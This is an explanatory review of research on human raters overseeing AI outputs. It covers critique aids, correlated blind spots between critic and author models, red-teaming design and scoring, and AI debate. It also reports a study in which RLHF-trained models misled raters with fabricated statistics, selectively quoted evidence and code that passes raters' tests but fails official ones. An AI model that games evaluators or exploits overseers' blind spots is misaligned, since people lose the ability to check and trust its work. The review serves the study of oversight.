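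Each participant who had AI help reported two posts, one that the AI got right and one that it got wrong. On the post it got wrong, the version that gave a single suggestion named the wrong provision, and the version that presented both sides gave its strongest arguments for that same provision.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

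The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is far too large to be chance, but the difference of about 5 points when it was right could easily be. If both estimates are accurate, the single suggestion leads to more correct reports only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Reading both sides took a median of 236 seconds per report, compared with 204 for the single suggestion.

When participants saw a single suggestion, the most harmful mistakes were near misses, where the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. The arguments helped most with these same mistakes, which is encouraging because a capable critic's mistakes will often be plausible. However, these figures compare the two aids only with each other, so they don't show that either is better than no aid. Participants also had to explain their choice, and their explanations were no better with either aid than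 without one.

In the DeepMind study, showing raters two opposing fact-checks avoided over-reliance, but these raters did no better than unaided ones when the AI was right. They may have ignored the fact-checks because the display was twice as long as the next longest aid. The team also had not trained the model to argue for both verdicts. Recchia and colleagues likewise found no overall benefit from GPT-4's arguments for both answers.

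The design of the German experiment may explain why its participants kept most of the benefit. Many of the provisions that the AI didn't favour had only weak or placeholder arguments, so participants still got a hint about the answer. They could benefit when the hint was good, but they could also see the other provisions. If every provision had come with equally strong arguments, they might have found it harder to choose the right one.

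### Rating first and seeing the aid afterwards

Having raters form a judgement before they read the critique may also protect that judgement, because raters who see the critique first may never form their own. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* reports a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of one conference paper and gave it similar ratings. Two of them never opened the paper, so they could not have found a flaw that the critique left out, however expert they were. All four said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing, which is less reassuring given that two of them skipped the paper.

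*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers complete their own assessment before they see the AI's. It then displays the two side by side, with the AI's reasons and supporting excerpts for each criterion. The developers intend this to prevent over-reliance on the AI, but they demonstrate the tool on a single paper and don't test whether the order makes a difference.

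Raters may be less likely to follow a wrong critique if they judge the output before seeing it. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, as evidence that requiring a decision before showing the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. The specialists in *DeepFact* judged the claims before seeing the AI agent's reasoning and usually resisted its mistakes, and EduPanel's experts rarely moved their scores towards the planted ones. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's output first, so something other than the order may explain these results.

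Rating first means the aid can't save time, because raters have to do all the work unaided before they get any help. People may also defend their first answer, which would explain why EduPanel's experts made so few changes even when the AI was right. Rating first also doesn't stop a shared aid from making raters' judgements more alike. Agreement among EduPanel's experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, after they saw the same AI judgements.

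With an unaided and an aided judgement of every item, the developer can see which verdicts the aid changed. If it also plants a few errors in both the answers and the critiques, it can measure how often raters accept good corrections and how often they give up correct verdicts.

### Why a critic may miss what the author missed

If the rater and the critic both overlook a flaw, changing the order in which they work will not reveal it. This may be common when the critic is the same model that wrote the answer, or a closely related one.

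A critic trained on the same text as the model it checks can catch many of that model's slips and still miss errors that come from their shared training. If much of the text gives the wrong year for a treaty, the model will probably write that year, and the critic will probably accept it because it would have written the same. An arithmetic slip is easier to catch, since a second attempt at the sum will often come out right and expose the mistake. Web access helps if the critic looks up the year, but a critic that finds nothing suspicious may not search. OpenAI's summary study suggested that even a model that recognises an answer as poor may fail to describe the flaw.

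Running a model many times doesn't solve this problem. If the error comes from training, most of the runs will repeat it, and the model's confidence will be high. In the DeepMind study, the accuracy figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 125 of these were among the sentences on which its confidence was above the threshold, so under hybridisation no person would have read them. After people with quotations had rated the hard sentences, about 168 errors remained in the whole set, and three-quarters of them were on sentences the AI had handled alone. (Some may be mistakes in the answer key, which also came from people.)

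*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they will match a third of the time. The researchers found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were individually more accurate.

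The last finding means that a stronger critic isn't necessarily more independent. But some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two good models might choose the same one because it is the most reasonable mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and they prefer one by Goel and colleagues (2025) when the probabilities that models assign to each option are available. That measure uses those probabilities and also counts agreement on right answers.

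Neither measure gives the probability that a critic will miss an author's error. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and only four of those questions are the same, as expected by chance. If they give the same wrong answer on all four, their agreement when both are wrong is 100%, yet knowing that one model got a question wrong doesn't help predict whether the other did. Criticising an answer is also a different task from choosing one, and a model might do better at it.

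Evidence from actual critics is suggestive but limited. OpenAI's code reviewer did worse on its own model's code than on human-written code, but perhaps only because the issues were harder to find. In the peer-review trial, ChatGPT found fault with the reviews by all four of the paper's original reviewers, but none with its own critique. It inferred a rating of 8 from that critique, while the four people had inferred a 5 or 6 from it. This was one critique of one paper, and a model can favour its own writing without sharing its factual errors.

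### How planted errors can hide the problem

A person who plants an error usually starts with a correct answer and makes it wrong. If the critic would have given the correct answer itself, the change will stand out. But the critic may miss a natural error because it would have made the same mistake.

In an extreme case, a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its training caused the other ten errors, and a critic built from the same model would make them too. An experimenter inserts an error into each of 20 correct answers. The critic flags all 20, a detection rate of 100%, but catches none of the ten natural errors, which are the ones the developer needs it to find.

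Real critics do better than this, since CriticGPT did well on naturally occurring bugs in code written by ChatGPT, a model from its own family. But a rater had already caught those bugs, so the test left out any that people and critics both overlook.

A fairer test would use errors that two unrelated models made on their own, and have each model critique both models' outputs. If each critic misses more of its own family's errors than of the other's, and the other critic easily finds the errors it missed, shared blind spots are a likely cause. People would have to identify the errors without help from either critic, or the answer key would leave out the errors that the critics miss.

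### What the rater and the critic miss together

How much a rater adds to a critic depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose the rater misses 50% of errors and the critic misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share is

0.5 × 0.2 + ρ × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10 + 0.20ρ.

For every 100 errors, this gives:

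| Correlation of misses | Both catch | Only the critic catches | Only the rater catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the rater misses every error the critic misses, so the rater adds no detection. This is the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, because the number of errors both miss can't exceed the number the critic misses. The rater could still help by rejecting the critic's false alarms. The table assumes that the rater accepts every correct criticism, so it shows the best the pair could do.

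The critic may also miss more natural errors than planted ones. Suppose the rater misses 50% of errors and the critic missed 20% in a test on planted errors. The developer would then expect the pair to miss 10%, assuming their misses are independent. But if the critic misses 50% of the natural errors made by a related model, the pair will miss 25% of those errors even if their misses are completely independent. That is two and a half times the expected rate.

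Two studies allow a rough estimate of how much the mistakes of people and AI fact-checkers overlap. In *DeepFact*, specialists misjudged 39% of the hidden claims, the agent misjudged 27%, and both were wrong on 11%. If their mistakes were independent, both would also be wrong on about 11%, so the correlation is close to zero. But most of those claims contained planted errors. The DeepMind study's hard sentences had no planted errors. On these, unaided people were wrong 29% of the time when the AI was right and 38% of the time when the AI was wrong, which gives a correlation of about 0.1. The team chose these sentences because the AI was uncertain about them, so the correlation might be higher on sentences where the AI was confidently wrong.

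Over-reliance can create a correlation where there was little before. For aided raters in the DeepMind study, the same calculation gives about 0.17 for those who saw quotations and 0.44 for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict. The people and sentences were similar across groups, so the increase comes mainly from the aid. (These figures can't be added directly to the table above because they cover all wrong judgements, including false alarms.) Something similar may have happened to the developers who reviewed code with ChatGPT's help, since they seem to have searched less once they had its review.

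Adding a second critic helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. Two critics that each miss 20% of errors will both miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 12% if the correlation is 0.5. Misses are more correlated between models from the same developer, so choosing the second critic from another developer should help, but it won't always. When Dong and colleagues replaced the Gemini model in their judge with a GPT model, the general leniency towards the videos' visual qualities disappeared. Both versions still overrated factual accuracy by a similar amount, 0.83 points for Gemini and 0.66 for GPT, although this comes from only 12 videos and one researcher's answer key. A second critic also adds false alarms. If each critic independently flags 10% of sound answers, together they will flag 19%, and the rater has to check all of them.

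## Does giving someone an adversarial role expose more errors?

A critique gives raters information, while an adversarial role gives them a different goal. This might help even when a model critic shares the author's blind spots, because a person who expects to find faults may look harder. But researchers study three quite different adversarial assignments:

| Assignment | What the person gets | What studies usually count |
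|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A system to make fail | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Flaw search | A finished answer | Share of known flaws found, and false alarms |
| Arguing a side | An answer to defend before a judge | Share of the judge's verdicts that are right |

Producing many failures in red-teaming doesn't show that someone is good at finding flaws in a given answer. A red-teamer might discover one type of request that makes a chatbot insult people, then vary it to produce fifty failures. These all come from a single weakness, and anyone could recognise the insults. The same person might read a medical answer and miss a wrong dose. Researchers also can't calculate a detection rate for red-teaming, because nobody knows how many failures the system could produce.

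Evidence from Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, suggests that attacking and judging are separate skills. In this Google DeepMind study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a model break content rules. Some had to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular demographic group, and members of that group carried out half of these attacks. They were no more successful than outsiders. But when people judged the finished conversations, members of the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of the relevant ones, compared with 41% for outsiders. (For stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be chance.)

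### How instructions steer red-teamers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. The researchers kept the instructions very open, suggesting some topics but not defining harm. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful.

The crowdworkers missed some types of attack. The researchers saw none that asked for harmful programs, even though the models had learned from computer code. In their own informal attempts, the researchers also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. They could have suggested more targets to the crowdworkers, but they wanted to encourage creativity and were unsure how to balance the two.

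Glaese and colleagues compared narrow and broad instructions for people attacking the model from which they built Sparrow. In 538 conversations, participants tried to make it break one specific rule. In another 540, they tried to make it say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then checked every conversation against all the rules. Participants given a particular rule were more likely to get the model to break it. The difference was especially large for the rule against financial advice, which people with broad instructions rarely targeted even though it was on their list. But at least 19 of the conversations with broad instructions contained harms that no specific rule covered.

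STAR took the narrow approach further by generating a separate instruction for each conversation. An instruction might specify which rule to target, which demographic group to mention, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. Participants chose only the topic. The resulting conversations mostly concerned gender stereotypes, racial bias and medical matters, as intended. Anthropic's conversations clustered around crime, malicious requests and explicit fiction, although its instructions didn't single these out. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't necessarily produce broader coverage. But they compared existing datasets that also differed in participants and models, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference.

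None of these exercises produced conversations that closely resembled the ones ordinary users reported as problems. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from STAR, Anthropic and a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, added some that users of a real system had flagged, and grouped them all by similarity. About 30% of the user-flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with 0.4% to 1.3% of those from the three red-teaming sources. Differences in writing style could have affected the grouping, but a gap this large suggests that a red team can miss common failures even when it finds many others.

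Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They also rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's, to name different harms at different levels of detail. A model followed each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined.

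Each set of instructions came from one of five originals, which determined whether it included examples or definitions, so other differences between the originals could explain these results. The experiment did properly vary the level of detail, which had a small and inconsistent effect. The success rate was 18.3% when the instructions named a broad type of harm, 16.1% when they named a subtype and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. This is compatible with the Sparrow result, because Glaese and colleagues counted violations of the named rule, while Feffer and colleagues counted any attack that obtained harmful compliance. Narrow instructions can change which failures people find without increasing the total. The newer experiment had no human participants, so its percentages may not apply to people.

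### The effect of the target and of pay

The number of failures found also depends on how well defended the target is. *IH-Challenge* (2026) tested this with red-teamers who could revise their attacks after each failed attempt. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, and on 11.7% against a version trained to resist such attacks. Adding a program that checked the trained version's output reduced their success rate to 7.1%. The red-teamers made more attempts per task against the stronger defences, so the lower success rates don't indicate less effort.

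In the Anthropic study, the model that was hardest to attack produced sixteen answers each time and showed only the two that another model scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues thought the attacked model was often harmless because it was evasive. A low attack success rate can therefore hide evasiveness, which a rater asked about helpfulness might notice.

The way people are paid affects what they look for. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned a fixed sum of $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and some reused a template, changing only a word or two, which let them finish more tasks without thinking much about each attack. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so their habits could shape the whole dataset. STAR paid participants for their time to remove the incentive to rush.

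The red-teamers in *IH-Challenge* competed for bounties. Each combination of a model and a task had a prize, usually $510, split among everyone who succeeded, so an attack that nobody else found earned much more than an obvious one. This seems a sensible way to encourage people to look for attacks that are hard to find, but none of these three studies compared payment methods on the same task.

The best evidence on pay comes from ordinary software. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's programme for rewarding outsiders who report security flaws. In July 2024, Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for the most serious flaws, and then received more high-value reports. Higher rewards may have attracted more skilled people or persuaded existing participants to spend more time. Either would help a company find flaws, but neither shows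 that paying raters more would improve their judgement of a particular answer.

### When people disagree about whether an attack worked

To calculate an attack success rate, someone also has to decide what counts as success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations that the original attackers had already rated. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Reducing the five-point ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. Attackers may have had their intentions in mind when rating, while the reviewers had only the conversation.

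The choice of judge affected one of the study's main findings. When a model trained to score harmfulness was the judge, larger models trained with RLHF appeared harder to attack, but the attackers' own success ratings showed no clear trend with size. Part of the problem was that some attackers lacked the knowledge to judge the outputs. For example, a crowdworker without training in chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

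More specific questions can reduce disagreement. When Glaese and colleagues asked whether a conversation broke any of their specific harm rules, agreement was 0.53, compared with 0.37 when they asked whether it was harmful in general. As with other rubrics, higher agreement shows that the ratings were more consistent, but not that they were more accurate.

STAR's annotators still disagreed often, with agreement of about 0.5. Some thought that a harmful stereotype in a fictional story broke the rules, while others didn't. Some blamed the attacker when a model produced harmful content only after a long attempt to trick it. If two annotators differed by at least two steps on a four-point scale, a third person read their reasons and added another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings because a majority vote could hide a reasonable minority view. They found the arbitrators' reasoning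 thoughtful, but had no answer key to check whether arbitration made the ratings more accurate.

Automatic judges also produce conflicting results. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight of them to the same 1,040 responses, half from Meta's Llama 2 and half from its Llama 3. A person judged that attacks had succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The automatic judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 according to one judge (1.9% against 4.4%) but more vulnerable according to another (7.7% against 3.5%).

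Some of these differences were errors, as when one judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other differences came from different ideas of success. A model that responds to a request for fake news with an obviously absurd story has complied, but the story is unlikely to mislead anyone. Wan and colleagues found that 23 of 76 red-teaming papers didn't define harm, so readers can't tell which kind of success they counted.

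### Searching a given answer for flaws

To test whether people catch more errors when told to look for them, an experiment could randomly assign raters to "rate this answer" or "find what is wrong with this answer", then compare how many known errors each group catches and how many sound answers it flags. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on AI outputs.

The study by Hosking and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but it can't show whether the crowdworkers who marked errors noticed more of them than those who gave overall scores, because the second group didn't list the errors they noticed. The error-markers also earned twice as much, at 60p per pair of outputs. The OpenAI summary experiment can't answer the question either, because everyone in it was asked to list flaws, with or without critiques. Contractors who insert bugs into code also have an adversarial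 role, but they create flaws instead of searching for them.

An instruction to find flaws might make raters more perceptive, or it might only make them readier to object. Suppose that each answer arouses some degree of suspicion, and a rater flags it when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the centres of the curves is

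d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage to a position on a standard bell curve. A larger d′ means that the rater is better at telling wrong answers from sound ones.

Take a rater who catches 30% of wrong answers and flags 5% of sound ones. This gives a d′ of −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12. The rater then lowers the threshold until they catch 50% of wrong answers:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
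|---|---|---|---|
| Told to rate the answer | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| Told to find flaws, only readier to object | 50% | 13% | 1.12 |
| Told to find flaws, more perceptive | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |

Detection rises by 20 percentage points in both of the lower rows, so a study without sound answers couldn't distinguish them. Lowering the threshold could still be worthwhile if missed errors have serious consequences, but the developer would have to expect more than twice as many sound answers to be flagged.

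### Overseers who redo the work

People given an adversarial role may not adopt it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. Participants had to check an AI system's marks on two exercises, each with 41 student answers. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check whether the marks were valid and identify possible errors.

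Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this unrealistic, because they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but said the format of the answers brought back old grading habits. Others felt bored, useless or frustrated.

Redoing the work can be worthwhile, since an independent judgement may protect against over-reliance. But with so little time per answer, someone who tries to regrade everything could leave many answers unchecked.

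After reflecting on the task, participants suggested more selective approaches. Some wanted to check unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. One participant, who wanted to find students the AI had unfairly failed, had a better experience than others in the same group. This participant thought excess points didn't hurt students, so this kind of search would not correct marks that were too high. Another checked answers with full marks but felt bad about taking points away. People given the same instruction to check for errors can therefore look for different ones, depending on what they want to prevent.

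The participants also designed screens that might keep overseers in their role. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because it encouraged people to work through every test. Others grouped the answers so that overseers could start with those where the AI was least confident. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many grading errors participants caught with either their original approach or the proposed screens, so the workshops show that people can drift out of an assigned role, but not how much this affects accuracy.

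A devil's advocate is more explicitly adversarial, opposing whatever the group seems to prefer. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) gave a language model this role during group decisions. One junior member felt less isolated because someone else had also disagreed. But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. These results are a reason to test devil's advocates among raters who are reluctant to contradict colleagues, but they don't show that devil's advocates help raters find flaws. An advocate required to disagree may also object to sound answers.

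### Arguing one side before a judge

Debate gives the adversarial role to two advocates, who argue for different answers before a judge decides which is right. This is meant to make false claims easier to recognise, because each advocate has a reason to expose the other's. Experiments with human judges have produced mixed results, partly because they compared debate with different baselines.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of roughly 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. In one condition, they had only the story. In a second, they also saw short quotations that writers had selected to support each answer, and in a third, they saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. The quotations improved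 accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Jain and colleagues later found something similar with fact-checks.

The writers couldn't respond to each other, so a false argument might have gone unchallenged. The team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. This time, the judges were the better half of a trial group and had up to five minutes per judgement. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results give no sign that debate helped. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were fairly sure, about 13% of answers were wrong with or without arguments.

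Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised them. With AI advocates, debate was no better than consultancy. The AI debaters gave less than half as much evidence from the story as human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. The AI consultants were also poor at arguing for wrong answers, which made them less likely to mislead judges.

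*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that, when the advocates were AIs, human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

| Experiment | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | 74.8% (text and quotations) | 72.2% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advocates | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
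| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advocates | 80% (one adviser) | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | 78% (one adviser) | 88% |

Debate has also helped with questions that aren't about a story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed factual claims, on which they might already have had opinions. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, more often than people who heard from a single consultant. Even with debate, people may not be the best available judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human judges after debate, at 69.8%, and models instructed to judge as particular kinds of people reached 78.5%.

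*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what people believed before and after a debate. On questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Prior knowledge of the answers can't explain this gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from hearing two sides argue. People might have learned as much from a short, neutral account of each discovery. On related topics, accuracy rose less, from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance.

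### When the judge can't read the text

In the two story experiments that found an advantage for debate, the advocates had read the text, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges had limited time but could look at the story themselves.

For example, one question in their follow-up experiment asked about the main concern of an alien ship, which wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. In the wrong answer, the masters were bounty hunters, although the story never mentions any. An adviser defending that answer could quote the ship's concern for its passengers and argue that bounty hunters want their captives alive. This might convince a judge without the text, though one with the text could check for any mention of bounty hunters. In a debate, the opponent could point out that the story never mentions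 them and challenge the other side to quote a passage that does.

Much of debate's advantage may therefore come from bringing out evidence that a single adviser would leave out. The mistakes in the 2024 experiment fit this explanation. Judges in consultancies most often went wrong because they couldn't extract the key evidence, while judges in debates usually went wrong because the advocate for the right answer performed poorly, often choosing weak quotations. Debate has less to add when judges can read the text and find evidence themselves. It had even less to add in the follow-up, where judges also had quotations for both answers even when they saw no arguments.

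This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the experiments also differed in their advocates, judges and time limits. A direct test would hold the same debates before two groups of judges and give only one group the text. It is also unclear whether judges need the advocates to answer each other or only need to hear both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads an argument for each answer but neither advocate sees what the other wrote. If judges still do better with debate, the rebuttals must be helping.

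How much debate helps raters probably depends on how easily they can check the answer. Someone comparing a summary with a two-page article is in a similar position to the judges who had the story. Someone assessing a long research report may have no practical way to read all its sources, so an opponent who knows them could help a lot.

The comparison with consultancy also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers assigned the adviser's answer at random and gave equal weight to right and wrong assignments. Suppose judges accept 94% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones. Their accuracy is then (94% + 62%) / 2 = 78%, the same as in that experiment. If the adviser were right nine times out of ten, the judges' accuracy would be 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 62% = 91%, higher than the 88% that judges achieved with debate. They would still accept 38% of the wrong answers,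 so a developer mainly concerned with missed errors might prefer debate despite its lower overall accuracy.

In the story experiments, one of the two answers was always right, but when raters compare real AI outputs, both may be wrong. If both answers contain the same error, neither advocate gains anything by mentioning it.

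## What changes when the answer was trained to win the rater's approval?

The experiments described so far gave raters a fixed set of answers. In practice, developers train models on raters' judgements, so each round of rating changes the errors that the next raters see. Training makes errors rarer when raters catch them and lower the answer's score, but errors they miss go unpenalised. Training may even make a missed error more common if it comes with something raters like, such as a confident tone.

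### How training changes the mix of errors

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 with an obvious flaw and 50 with a subtle one. Raters catch 80% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, for a total of 40 + 10 = 50. An aid that raises those rates to 95% and 25% brings the total to 60.

Now suppose that training on the raters' judgements shifts the mix to 10 obvious flaws and 90 subtle ones. Unaided raters catch 8 + 18 = 26, and aided raters catch 32. The aid's detection rate for each kind of flaw hasn't changed, but aided raters now catch far fewer flaws than unaided raters caught before the training.

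After training, an aid's value depends mostly on how well it works on subtle flaws, which an overall detection rate doesn't reveal. A second aid might do nothing for obvious flaws but double the detection of subtle ones:

| | Obvious flaws caught | Subtle flaws caught | Total, 50 obvious and 50 subtle | Total, 10 obvious and 90 subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 20% | 50 | 26 |
| First aid | 95% | 25% | 60 | 32 |
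| Second aid | 80% | 40% | 60 | 44 |

A trial on the original model would find the two aids equally good.

The detection rate can fall even when the model has improved. If training removed only the 50 errors that unaided raters caught, 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors would remain, and raters would catch 16 of them. The detection rate would fall from 50% to 32%, but raters would miss 34 errors instead of 50. In the earlier example, training made errors harder to see without making the model right more often, so the number of missed errors rose from 50 to 74. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure how often the model is right and how often raters accept its wrong answers, before and after training.

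### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports both measurements for two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test for the problem (34 on average). Both models were small and had first learned to imitate sample answers.

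The team then trained the models further with three rewards. Two were for the reading task. One came from a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own requests, and the other from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar reading questions. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it imitated how raters checked programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. The correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts was only 0.49.

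The raters were better prepared than most crowdworkers. For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The team removed people who did badly in a practice round and paid more for correct verdicts. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

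| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF, but the models were right barely more often than before. In the second row, raters were wrong more than half the time after the training.

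The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. That left about 100 questions for each comparison. More than 70% of the raters on the reading task and nine of the ten on the programming task made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because it rests on so few people. The raters tried just as hard on the trained model's answers, using their full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on its programs than on the original model's.

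The team also trained models on correctness, rewarding a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. These models were right more often than those trained on flawed rewards, and when they were wrong, raters were much less likely to accept their answers. This comparison used only 160 of the 250 questions, but it suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method, made wrong answers more convincing.

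### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before RLHF, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers. It might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, so the rater could tell something was wrong. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to spot.

Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's was more believable. One question asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with fabricated economic figures, and a rater commented that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, the model quoted real sentences from the passage selectively. A rater who looked for those sentences would find them and might become more confident in the wrong answer.

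In the programming task, the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the rater's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's, but it passed every test the raters tried. They easily found the fault in the original model's program.

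The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which these programs were good at passing. Raters also tended to look first for lines that would crash in unusual cases, such as code that asks for the eleventh item in a list of ten. The trained model's programs contained fewer of these mistakes.

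### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They described the training as standard RLHF, which would mean that ordinary practice produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and challenged that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR's blog track in 2026.

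The critics found two serious problems in the reading task. The first was that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the model received roughly a tenth of a typical one. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

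The second problem was that the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument from the model being trained, but not the story. It therefore couldn't check a quotation or tell whether an answer was right, though it could still reward an argument for sounding good. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the answer either, so its main way to get a higher reward was to argue more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. The model also chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

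The critics then gave both models the full stories. To do this, they had to replace the original model, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

To see how much the full stories contributed, they went back to the shortened stories and the reward model without access to the story, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the stories. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Either the newer model or the new instructions had been enough to remove it, which suggests the original result was fragile.

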